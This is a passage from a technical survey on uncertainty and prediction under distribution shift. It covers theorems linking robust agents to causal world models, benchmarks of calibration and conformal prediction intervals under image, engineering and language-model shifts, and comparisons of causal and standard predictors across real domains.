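In Richens and Everitt's general setting, a causal graph connects a finite set of variables, each with finitely many values. The agent observes some of them and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The theorems assume two things about the task:

- The decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. Ordinary prediction meets this condition, but discharging a patient from intensive care does not, because the discharge can affect whether the patient deteriorates.
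- No single policy is optimal for every distribution of the variables. (A policy is a rule that maps inputs to decisions.)

The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Examples include fixing a variable at a constant and reversing it. The family also includes every mixture of such interventions with chosen probabilities, as well as shifts that hide some of the agent's inputs. The agent receives an exact description of each shift. Adapting to an unknown shift is harder, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

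Regret is the expected utility of the best policy for the shifted environment minus that of the agent's policy. Richens and Everitt prove three theorems:

- Theorem 1: if the agent has zero regret under every shift in the family, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that directly or indirectly influence the utility.
- Theorem 2: if its regret is at most δ under every shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the graph may lack some weak causal links.
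- Theorem 3: conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. Transportability theory had already established this for exact models.

The first two theorems hold for "almost all" tasks, meaning all except finely tuned ones. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and the utility depends only on the outcome's average, the agent's decisions would carry no information about that variable.

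### Finding probabilities from the point where the decision changes

The proof shows how an observer could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. In a simple example, a binary variable Y is 0 with probability 70%, and an agent with no inputs gets a utility of 1 for guessing Y correctly. The observer knows the agent's utility function but not the probabilities of Y's values.

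Consider a shift that leaves Y alone with probability q and otherwise sets it to 1. The expected utilities are

guess 0: 0.7q

guess 1: 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q.

Guessing 1 is better when q is below 5/7, and guessing 0 is better when q is above it. The observer tries many values of q, sees the agent's guess change at 5/7, and calculates that Y is 0 with probability 1/(2 × 5/7) = 70%.

To test whether another variable X causes Y, the observer repeats this with X fixed at each of its values. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, work through a case where the 70% applies when X is fixed at 0. When X is fixed at 1, the probability that Y is 0 is only 10%. The difference shows that X affects Y. (They define the utility as "D AND Y", where D is the decision, but their calculation rewards a decision that matches Y.)

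With more variables, the observer holds all the others fixed, so only direct causes make a difference. The proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards to their causes, at each step using the probabilities already found.

A nearly optimal agent may change its guess slightly too early or too late. With a regret of up to 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, which gives estimates between 67% and 74%. This is precise enough to detect the effect of X in the example, but not an effect that moves the probability from 70% to 68%.

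Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random environments with two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the pre-shift difference in expected utility between its two possible decisions. The observer still found the correct causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

The theorem requires robustness to far more shifts than occur between real hospitals, including interventions on variables the agent never observes and mixtures that set the outcome itself with any chosen probability. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to imply less complete causal knowledge, but prove no theorem for that case. A model that works well at five new hospitals may therefore contain very little of the causal graph.

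### When only P(X) changes

The theorem does not imply that the agent has a causal model if only P(X) changes and the agent observes X. The best decision at each x then depends only on P(Y|X = x) and the utility, so the same policy is optimal in every target domain. Ceriscioli and Mohan note more generally that an agent needs no causal model if shifts never change the optimal policy.

Such a policy may not even reveal P(Y|X). For example, predicting that Y equals X is optimal whether this is true 80% or 60% of the time. To find the exact probability, the observer needs shifts that intervene on Y, which are not covariate shifts.

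Richens and Everitt state that adapting to covariate and label shifts requires identifying the causal relations between features and labels, but their example of covariate shift is an intervention on X in a graph where Y causes X. Such an intervention generally changes P(Y|X), as reversing X did above, so it is not covariate shift in the sense used here. When P(Y|X) is unchanged and overlap holds, an agent can learn P(Y|X) from the source, so the theorem does not show that it needs causal knowledge.

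### Where the causal knowledge comes from

Richens and Everitt point out that if an algorithm computes low-regret policies for all these shifts from its training data, then the data and any assumptions built into the algorithm must together identify the causal model. Labelled data from a single source are generally not enough to identify it, however large the sample or sophisticated the trained model.

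The additional information can take several forms:

- Assumptions about the mechanisms, such as independent additive noise, can sometimes identify the causal direction from source data alone.
- Unlabelled target inputs can help if the agent knows which variable someone changed. In the first example, setting Y to 1 for everyone raises the share of cases with X = 1 from 50% to 80% if Y causes X, but leaves it at 50% if X causes Y.
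- Trial and error in each target also works. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who adapts to a changed group of patients by trying treatments and observing the results.

Data from many domains can contain the effects of interventions, so nobody has to label the data as causal or supply a graph. The theorem also implies little about what the agent knows before a shift. If a system retrained by trial and error in every target domain, an observer could extract the causal model from the resulting policies, even if the system could not have predicted the effect of any intervention beforehand.

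### Many goals instead of many shifts

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. The agent observes the environment's full state, and its actions affect the next state. The world model that the theorem recovers is the probability P of each next state given the current state and action.

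This proof also relies on finding the point where a decision changes. Suppose an action moves a machine from state A to state B with probability 30%. The agent will try the action 100 times and must first commit to one of two goals, reaching B at most k times or reaching it more than k times. A good agent chooses the second goal when k is small and the first when k is large. The choice changes near k = 30, so dividing the value of k at the change by 100 gives an estimate of the probability.

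If the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible for all goals with up to n successive sub-goals, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The 100 attempts correspond to n = 201, so with δ = 0.1 the error is at most about 5 percentage points. A second theorem shows that an agent whose goals concern only the next step need not have learned these probabilities.

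This result is weaker than the 2024 theorem in a way that matters for dataset shift. Richens and colleagues explain that the transition probabilities generally do not determine whether one variable causes another within the same state. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They also note that this result shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

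Later papers relax the assumptions of both theorems. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, argues that the 2024 theorem covers only "a very limited set of decision tasks" because it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this restriction, which makes the result relevant to decisions such as discharging a patient.

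Two papers extend the 2025 theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose at random and do not observe the full state. For random choices, the proof requires δ < 1/2. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret. This condition is more realistic because the agents that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely on some goals but still yielded accurate world models on average. Nayebi also shows that the recovered model generally cannot answer counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment.

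Real models rarely receive a description of the shift. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that have to infer their domain from experience. They prove that if two domains require clearly different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish those domains when the agent reaches that state. The memory need not distinguish them if the same action works in both.

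An agent that predicts Y can use one rule for both the covariate shift and label shift targets described earlier, but the doctor who treats patients with a risk above 30% has to tell the targets apart. Even then, the doctor only needs to know whether the risk at X = 0 is above or below 30%. To recover the full dynamics, Yamin and colleagues therefore also assume that the memory can predict the results of a rich set of additional test goals.

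### Why guarantees without a causal graph are still possible

The methods in earlier sections do not contradict these theorems, because they cover fewer shifts or promise less than near-optimal decisions:

| Method | Shifts covered | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Changes in P(X) with known w(x) | Average coverage |
| Universal adaptability | Changes in P(X) with w(x) on a list | A nearly correct average prediction |
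| Prediction sets for a divergence ball | Any shift within the chosen radius | Coverage, at the price of wider sets |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Any sequence of cases | Long-run coverage, using each outcome after it occurs |

Coverage requires the least knowledge, because a prediction set containing every possible outcome achieves it under any intervention. Requiring low regret rules out such uninformative predictions when they lead to worse decisions.

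Low regret does not imply calibration either. An agent could make the best decision under every shift and report 99% confidence each time. An observer could work out the correct probabilities from its decisions, but the reported confidence would mislead a user who relied on it.

Calibration under every intervention does require some causal knowledge. A calibrated model's average prediction equals the frequency of the outcome, so if a model stays calibrated when someone sets X to 0 or to 1, the difference between its average predictions in the two cases is the effect of X on Y. But calibration need not reveal the rest of the causal graph. In the cause-and-symptom example, predicting Y from C alone stays calibrated under any intervention on the symptom S. This calibration shows that S does not affect Y, but it does not show how Y affects S. An agent with low regret would also have to know how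 Y affects S. If someone reverses the sign of S, an agent with that knowledge can achieve a squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the prediction from C alone.

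## Controlled experiments on uncertainty methods under shift

When the assumptions behind a guarantee fail, only experiments can show how large the errors become. Researchers who choose or construct a shift know roughly which of the three requirements it breaks and have the target labels to check the results.

### Corrupted images and the limits of temperature scaling

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of this kind. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test images, made with 16 types of distortion at five intensities. They also trained a model to predict clicks on online ads and simulated change over time by replacing some values of its categorical features with random ones.

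A corrupted image keeps its label, and Ovadia and colleagues call these corruptions covariate shift. But the source data contain hardly any heavily blurred images, so the source and target overlap poorly. The advertising data violate the requirement that P(Y|X) stay the same, because any given feature value is weaker evidence of a click once some values are random.

The comparison included three common ways to improve an ordinary network's probabilities:

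- Temperature scaling divides the network's scores for the classes by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. With two classes and T = 2, a probability of 95% becomes 81%. The analyst chooses T on held-out source data.
- Dropout switches off random units at prediction time and averages many such predictions.
- An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, here ten, each trained from different random starting weights.

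The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points. With several classes, this error compares the probability of the predicted class with how often that prediction is right. The first number is the median over the shifted versions of each dataset, and the second is the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceed.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
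| Ordinary network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Temperature scaling helped on the images, but much less under strong corruption, because it uses the same temperature T for every input and can't adjust for harder images. On the advertising data it did more harm than good. The ensemble did best on strongly corrupted images. Its networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so averaging their predictions lowers the confidence. Extra capacity does not explain the result, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

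Later studies have confirmed that temperature scaling works poorly on newer models too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large models pretrained on satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one model's calibration error was 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after. Ensembles helped only partly. Using a Gaussian process as the final layer roughly halved the model's overconfidence at similar accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues had also tried a Gaussian process, but found no advantage over other last-layer methods.

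Recalibration on source data can also worsen calibration under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that it improved the calibration of recent image classifiers under mild corruption but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, and even on ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates the original ImageNet. This can happen when a model is underconfident on source data, because recalibration raises its confidence and the shift then lowers its accuracy.

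### Lowering confidence in advance

Artificial corruptions may not resemble the shifts that occur in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. The tests included mammogram classifiers on images from other scanners, tissue classifiers on slides from hospitals with other staining methods, wildlife classifiers on images from cameras in new places, and photograph classifiers on sketches and paintings. Several of these shifts also change how common each class is, so P(Y|X) may change along with the distribution of inputs.

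Without recalibration, training with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation produced the best-calibrated models under shift. Both methods penalise confidence. Label smoothing replaces the training label of 1 with a slightly smaller number, and entropy regularisation rewards predictions that spread probability over several classes. Together they halved the calibration error on two of the eight tasks compared with standard training, and gave the lowest calibration error of all the training methods on seven. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than the standard one.

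For single models, the most effective recalibration used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the held-out source data, about one for every ten source images, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to any class. Temperature scaling fitted to this mixture did at least as well under shift as a more complex method designed for shifts. It worked for both everyday photographs and mammograms, even though the latter look nothing like textures.

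The likely reason is that a model that gives texture photographs confident labels fits the mixture badly, so the fitted temperature rises and the model becomes less confident about everything. This helps whenever the shift lowers accuracy, but it worsens calibration when there is no shift. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time on the source and 70% on the target. Its calibration errors are 0 and 20 points. If it states 80% instead, both errors are 10 points. Roschewitz and colleagues found such a trade-off on five of the eight tasks, where methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on the source. To do better on both, a method has to lower confidence more for target inputs than for source inputs.

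Ensembles of three models improved calibration on both source and target. But the texture photographs often made the ensembles' calibration worse, including under shift, probably because averaging already lowers confidence and a higher temperature then lowers it too far. Temperature scaling gave better calibration under shift when applied to each model before averaging, and better calibration on the source when applied to the averaged prediction.

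The best results came from ensembles of models that were pretrained at large scale and then trained on the task. Size does not explain the advantage, because among models without pretraining, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. But pretraining also makes it less clear what counts as a shift. Images from the web probably include many sketches and paintings, so a model pretrained on them may already have been trained on drawings even if the task's training data contains none.

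### Seven engineering datasets and three degrees of shift

The studies so far concern classification. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods for producing 95% prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets. They chose a meaningful shift variable for each dataset, such as the age of concrete or the speed of a ship, and compared three situations:

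- Without shift, they divided the source cases into training and test cases at random.
- Under soft shift, a case's chance of belonging to the source falls smoothly as the shift variable rises. A case one standard deviation above the average has a likelihood ratio about 20 times that of a case one standard deviation below it. On five datasets this shift satisfies all three requirements, and w(x) has a known formula.
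- Under hard shift, the source and target are separate regimes. On five datasets the target lies entirely beyond the source's range. For example, the models learn from buildings with glazing ratios up to 25% and predict the heating demand of buildings with 40%. The other two datasets involve aircraft engines with a new type of fault, and an air-quality sensor that the researchers calibrated before December and used through the winter.

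No method used target labels, and the researchers tuned every method on source data only. The table shows average coverage over the seven datasets for nine of the methods. The worst group is the subgroup with the lowest coverage, such as one band of concrete ages. Width is the average interval length as a share of the whole range of outcomes.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
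|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees that predict a mean and a spread | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal, tree quantiles | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
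| Conformal, Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal, tree quantiles | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88%, where it answers | 36%, where it answers |

Without shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every dataset, as the theory predicts. Soft shift reduced average coverage modestly, but most methods lost another 5 to 10 percentage points in their worst group. On three datasets the groups are bands of the shift variable, so the average hides the largest errors, which occur where the target is furthest from the source.

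Under hard shift, mean coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return a finite interval. Three of the five datasets with extrapolation come from simulators or towing-tank tests, where the same physics produces the source and the target, so the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. On these datasets, the intervals clearly fail from a lack of overlap between source and target inputs.

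Coverage can also fail without shift if the held-out cases are not really new. The engine data contain many measurements of each engine. When Lawal and colleagues held out random measurements instead of whole engines, the coverage of split conformal prediction on new engines fell from 96% to 90%. In the worst group, it fell from 90% to 78%. The model had been trained on other measurements of the same engines, so its errors on the held-out measurements were too small and the intervals were too narrow.

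### Three ways to miss

Lawal and colleagues identify a different cause of failure for each of three families of methods.

Tree-based models predict a constant outside the range of their training data, because a decision tree splits inputs at thresholds and gives every input beyond the last threshold the same prediction. In the building example, the quantile forest and the conformal tree method both predicted an average heating demand of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%. The observed average was 25.4. All the tree-based methods that always answer covered between 2% and 4% of these buildings. Conformal prediction could not fix the intervals, because it widened them according to errors at lower glazing ratios, where the predictions were good. On yacht hulls, whose resistance rises steeply with speed, the same methods covered none of the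 target cases.

A Gaussian process returns to its prior away from the data, so its intervals widen. How much they widen depends on the kernel, which sets how quickly the prior correlation between two outcomes falls as their inputs move apart. On data about wear in a ship's gas turbine, the default kernel covered every target case, with intervals twice as long as the range of outcomes. Choosing the kernels that performed best on source data reduced coverage to 80% on the turbine data but raised it from 8% to 48% on the building data. These changes were no smaller when the Gaussian process was wrapped in conformal prediction. Choosing kernels this way then took coverage from 100% to 54% on the turbine data and from 25% to 72% on the building data. As with the prior for a feature that never varies, source data cannot determine which kernel is right where there are no source cases.

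Ensembles were better at ranking their errors than at estimating their size. The rank correlation between an interval's width and the size of the model's error had a median of 0.65 across datasets under hard shift, yet the intervals covered only 60% of outcomes. An engineer could have used the widths to decide which predictions to check first. With some target labels, one could probably stretch the intervals to reach 95% coverage and keep the ranking, but Lawal and colleagues did not test this. Stretching split conformal intervals would not help rank errors, since those intervals all have the same width.

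### When weighted conformal prediction declines to answer

Lawal and colleagues count an infinite interval from weighted conformal prediction as an abstention. They estimate the weights w(x) with a classifier, as Tibshirani and colleagues did.

Under soft shift, the weights did what the theory promises. On six datasets where the researchers could compare like with like, they raised average coverage from 91% to 95%, and coverage in the worst group from 83% to 92%. The price was abstention on the smaller datasets. For 95% intervals, a new case with the target's average weight gets an infinite interval when n/K², which the effective sample size approximates, is below 19. The results fit this calculation well:

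| Dataset, soft shift | Effective sample size | Share of cases without a finite interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yacht hulls | 7 | 76% |
| Buildings | 12 | 54% |
| Concrete | 38 | 26% |
| The other four | 125 or more | At most 1% |

A better estimate of w(x) would not have helped, because the problem was a shortage of relevant source cases. Lawal and colleagues could test this on six datasets where they knew the true ratio. With exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of cases instead of 26%, and its coverage was about the same.

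Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of target cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets with extrapolation. Abstaining is right when the source contains nothing comparable, but it leaves an engineer to decide almost every case by other means. The method also doesn't always abstain when it should. It answered for 3% of the older concrete samples, about eight in each run, and covered only 67% of them. The source contains no concrete of that age, so the true w(x) is infinite, but the classifier gave these samples finite weights.

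The effective sample size, which Lawal and colleagues recommend monitoring as a warning sign, is a poor indicator of missing overlap. On the turbine data under hard shift it was 86, well above the level that caused trouble under soft shift, yet the method abstained on every case. The formula includes only the weights of held-out source cases, so it doesn't reflect a new case whose weight is larger than all of theirs. The share of new cases with infinite intervals is more informative.

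### Extrapolation and conditional shift

On average, the 11 methods that never abstain covered 46% of target cases in the five datasets with extrapolation and 81% in the two that Lawal and colleagues classify as conditional shifts. Two datasets are too few to show that conditional shift is generally milder, and a larger change in P(Y|X) could have reduced coverage much further.

Conditional shift is harder to notice. For the engines with a new type of fault, weighted conformal prediction returned a finite interval in 63% of cases and covered 97% of them. This coverage is good but was not guaranteed, because the new fault changed P(Y|X).

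The air-quality task shows such a failure over time. The models estimate carbon monoxide concentration from five sensor signals, temperature and humidity. On held-out hours from before December, coverage was between 93% and 97% for four methods. From December to March, monthly coverage was 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process and 86% to 93% for the conformal tree method. Coverage fell as soon as the season changed and stayed low, so good autumn results did not predict the drop.

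The shift in this dataset is probably not purely conditional. At most 1.6% of winter hours fall outside the source range on any single input, but the effective sample size was only 33, compared with 579 without shift. Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 68% of winter hours. Unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a strong sensor signal on a cold, dry day, would explain this. Checking one input at a time can therefore miss a lack of overlap.

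### Language models on unfamiliar tasks

Overlap is even harder to judge for language models because users usually do not know what text a model learned from, so they cannot tell whether a question resembles it. A researcher can only define a narrower source, such as the maths problems used to train or adjust the model's confidence.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained language models to state their confidence on maths problems, then tested them on three other question sets. The model states one probability before it starts to reason and another after it answers. Training rewards the first for matching the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second for matching whether the given answer is correct. The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, of a 30-billion-parameter model. GPQA consists of difficult science questions,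 and TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge.

| Training | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence training | 13.7 | 24.8 | 29.8 | 88.7 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 2.3 | 19.0 | 18.3 | 75.6 |
| Confidence after answering only | 2.9 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 43.7 |
| CALIBER | 2.2 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 39.9 |
| *Share of CALIBER's answers that were correct* | *81.7%* | *58.0%* | *57.0%* | *4.9%* |

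All three kinds of confidence training look almost equally good on maths, but Finlay and colleagues used the maths test questions to choose which version of each model to report, so these figures are somewhat too favourable. On the other questions the methods differ widely. The model that stated its confidence only before reasoning gave correct maths answers hardly more confidence than incorrect ones. A model that states about 83% confidence in every answer is well calibrated if 83% of its answers are right. On SimpleQA, about 5% of the answers were right, and the confidence-before-reasoning model's error was 76 points, which is what a model would get by stating about 80% for every answer there too.

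CALIBER transferred best to GPQA and TriviaQA, but on SimpleQA its error was still 40 points. In a further test with a smaller model, calibration on the source data was a poor guide to calibration under shift. Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, so that each probability learned to match the wrong quantity. On maths, the source data, the calibration error was 2.4 points with the swapped targets and 2.8 with the correct ones. On SimpleQA, it was 52.9 points with the swapped targets and 29.6 with the correct ones.

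Transfer also fails for methods that adjust confidence after training. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) calibrate confidence without knowing any correct answers. They ask a model each question twice and record whether the two answers agree. They then adjust a confidence score to predict agreement, using either the model's own token probabilities or a new score learned from its internal activity. The next table compares calibration errors when the calibration and test questions come from the same dataset and when they come from different ones.

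| Method | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | Question answering, same dataset | Question answering, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Adjusted token probabilities | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 |
| Learned score, then adjusted | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 |
| Agreement among 100 new answers | 3.7 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 14.1 |

Adjusting the token probabilities more than halved the error within a maths dataset, but on the other maths dataset the adjusted error was higher than the raw error. The first and last methods learn nothing from a source, so changing the source has almost no effect on them. Asking the test question 100 times gave the lowest errors after a change of dataset, but few applications could run that much computation. Repeated sampling can still mislead when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

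A change of language did less damage. Zollo and colleagues divided eight languages into groups, calibrated on maths questions in one group and tested on another. The raw error was 13.5 points, and their two methods reduced it to 8.1 and 7.6. They prove a guarantee without shift, but it covers how often a model's answers agree with each other, not how often they are correct. They note that even this guarantee no longer holds under shift.

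A change in question difficulty alone can make a model's confidence less accurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used a preregistered analysis plan to test 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones.

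Michael and colleagues designed a task to separate difficulty from subject matter. They asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and age will die, and to state the probability that the guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. United States life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year range, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. When the best achievable probability fell by 10 percentage points, overconfidence grew by about 7 points in ordinary chat models and by less than 2 points in models trained to reason at length.

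The results from Michael and colleagues imply that a model whose confidence falls too little as questions get harder will become more overconfident as the share of hard questions rises. This was not strictly a test of shift, because they did not fit confidence on one dataset and apply it to another.

### When the model changes and the data do not

Conformal coverage can also fail when source and target have the same distribution. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, set the conformal threshold and then changed how the language model runs. They varied the temperature, which divides the model's scores as in temperature scaling, and the quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. They tested all 12 combinations of four temperatures and three quantisation levels on eight small models.

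A simplified example shows why the temperature matters. Suppose the score of a possible answer is 1 minus its probability, and the threshold set at a temperature of 2 is 0.8, so the prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. Suppose also that the model prefers the wrong answer to a question with two options. The right answer has a probability of 33% at a temperature of 2, so the set includes it, but only 6% at a temperature of 0.5, so the set leaves it out.

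Doula and Mühlhäuser ran the models at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit weights and aimed for 90% coverage. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, coverage averaged 90.2% when the threshold came from the same setting. It averaged 63.9% with thresholds from the other 11 settings, and 50.8% with the worst setting for each model. Coverage fell less on the other three benchmarks. With mismatched thresholds, it averaged 82.7% on CommonsenseQA and 86.3% on DBpedia-14, and stayed within a few points of the target on MobileActions.

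Nine of the 11 other settings differ in temperature, so these averages mostly reflect temperature and do not isolate the effect of quantisation. The size of the loss also varied widely between models, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple order of settings that predicted it.

All three requirements hold here. The model changes, but the questions and their correct answers keep the same distribution, so w(x) is 1 everywhere and reweighting would change nothing. This shift is much easier to repair than the others in this section because the old labelled questions are still valid. An operator who knows the new setting can run those questions through the model again and compute a new threshold. If the setting may vary without the operator's knowledge, the operator can use the largest threshold from all 12 settings, which restored the intended coverage in nearly every test but made the prediction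 sets larger.

### What a benchmark can settle

A single experiment is enough to refute a general claim. Experiments have shown that models with good calibration on source data can be poorly calibrated elsewhere, and that conformal intervals can lose their coverage when a model extrapolates.

Rankings of methods are less secure because they depend on which shifts the researchers chose. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiments, the mean-field Bayesian approximation clearly did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits. It did worst on the advertising data, and the researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet. Lawal and colleagues scored intervals for both width and coverage, and no method had the best score on more than two of the seven datasets under hard shift. A statistical test found no consistent ranking, but with only seven datasets, the test could detect only large differences.

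An analyst also cannot reliably pick the right method by testing candidates on source data. Lawal and colleagues measured how much tuning improved each method's score on source validation data and on test data. The rank correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 without shift and 0.40 under soft shift, but 0.04 under hard shift, where the tuned version beat the default settings 49% of the time.

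A method that succeeds on a benchmark can still fail on the next shift. Suppose a method had kept its coverage on all seven datasets, and that these were a random sample of the shifts engineers meet. A method that fails on 35% of such shifts would still pass all seven tests 5% of the time. Repeating each experiment with new random seeds does not help, because it measures the variation within a dataset and adds no new shifts. Real benchmarks are not even random samples, because researchers choose datasets that are public and have labels.

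The results are more useful to someone who expects a particular kind of shift. A clinic replacing its mammography scanner can learn something from tests on other scanners if the new machine differs from the old one in similar ways, which the clinic has to judge from knowledge of the machines. Lawal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for extrapolation, where they see three options: obtaining labelled measurements from the target, using physical knowledge of the outcome, or not predicting. In the building example, an engineer who knew that heating demand keeps rising with the glazing ratio could have rejected the tree models' flat predictions before measuring any new buildings.

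## Comparisons of causal and standard predictors across real domains

Causal theory identifies features whose relation to the outcome survives a given shift, but data are needed to find out how often real regions, schools or hospitals differ in ways that make those features the better choice. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared causal and standard predictors on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models in some domains and tested them in another. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were at least as accurate as models restricted to causes, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one.

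### Sorting features into causes and effects

Nobody knows the full causal graph for tasks like these, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, official guidance and the advice of a medical practitioner. They call a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A larger "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly affect the outcome but may also respond to it. A feature is anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the feature affects the outcome.

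One task is to predict from survey answers whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the domains. The causal features are sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Weight, diet, exercise and alcohol are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. The anti-causal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease, all of which diabetes makes more likely.

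The table gives the number of features in each set for five of the tasks. The arguably causal set includes the causal one.

| Task | What separates the domains | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Unemployment | Education level | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Income | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
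| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

The strict definition makes some causal sets very small. For predicting death in hospital, the set consists of age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, with no vital signs.

### Results in the 16 tasks

The main comparison involved about 42,000 models, including boosted trees, neural networks for tabular data and several methods designed for robustness. The causal features often carried too little information to be useful. In seven tasks, models that used only these features did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. Models that used the arguably causal features did better than those that used only the causal ones in all 16 tasks, again within the margin of error, but never better than models that used all features.

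Causal models generally did not lose less accuracy in a new domain. The drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. Causal features had a clear advantage only for death in hospital, where the model predicted survival for everyone. The drops with all features and with the arguably causal set were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

Some of the absolute differences in accuracy are small. In the diabetes plots, every feature set, and even a constant prediction, has roughly 82% to 84% accuracy in the new domain. For unemployment, the range is roughly 94% to 97%. Such narrow ranges are common when one outcome is rare, because a constant prediction is then right most of the time. The conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight.

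Five tasks have anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome. These features alone predicted no better than a constant in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Automated methods did not make the causal approach more successful. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in only one of six tasks. Another discovery algorithm listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly an effect.

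Errors in sorting the features are unlikely to explain the result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added other features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. They found exceptions in only one task, which was to predict whether a pupil at a new school answers a question correctly. In that task, accuracy improved when they left out the skill that the question tests. That skill is clearly a cause, so this exception does not favour causal predictors either.

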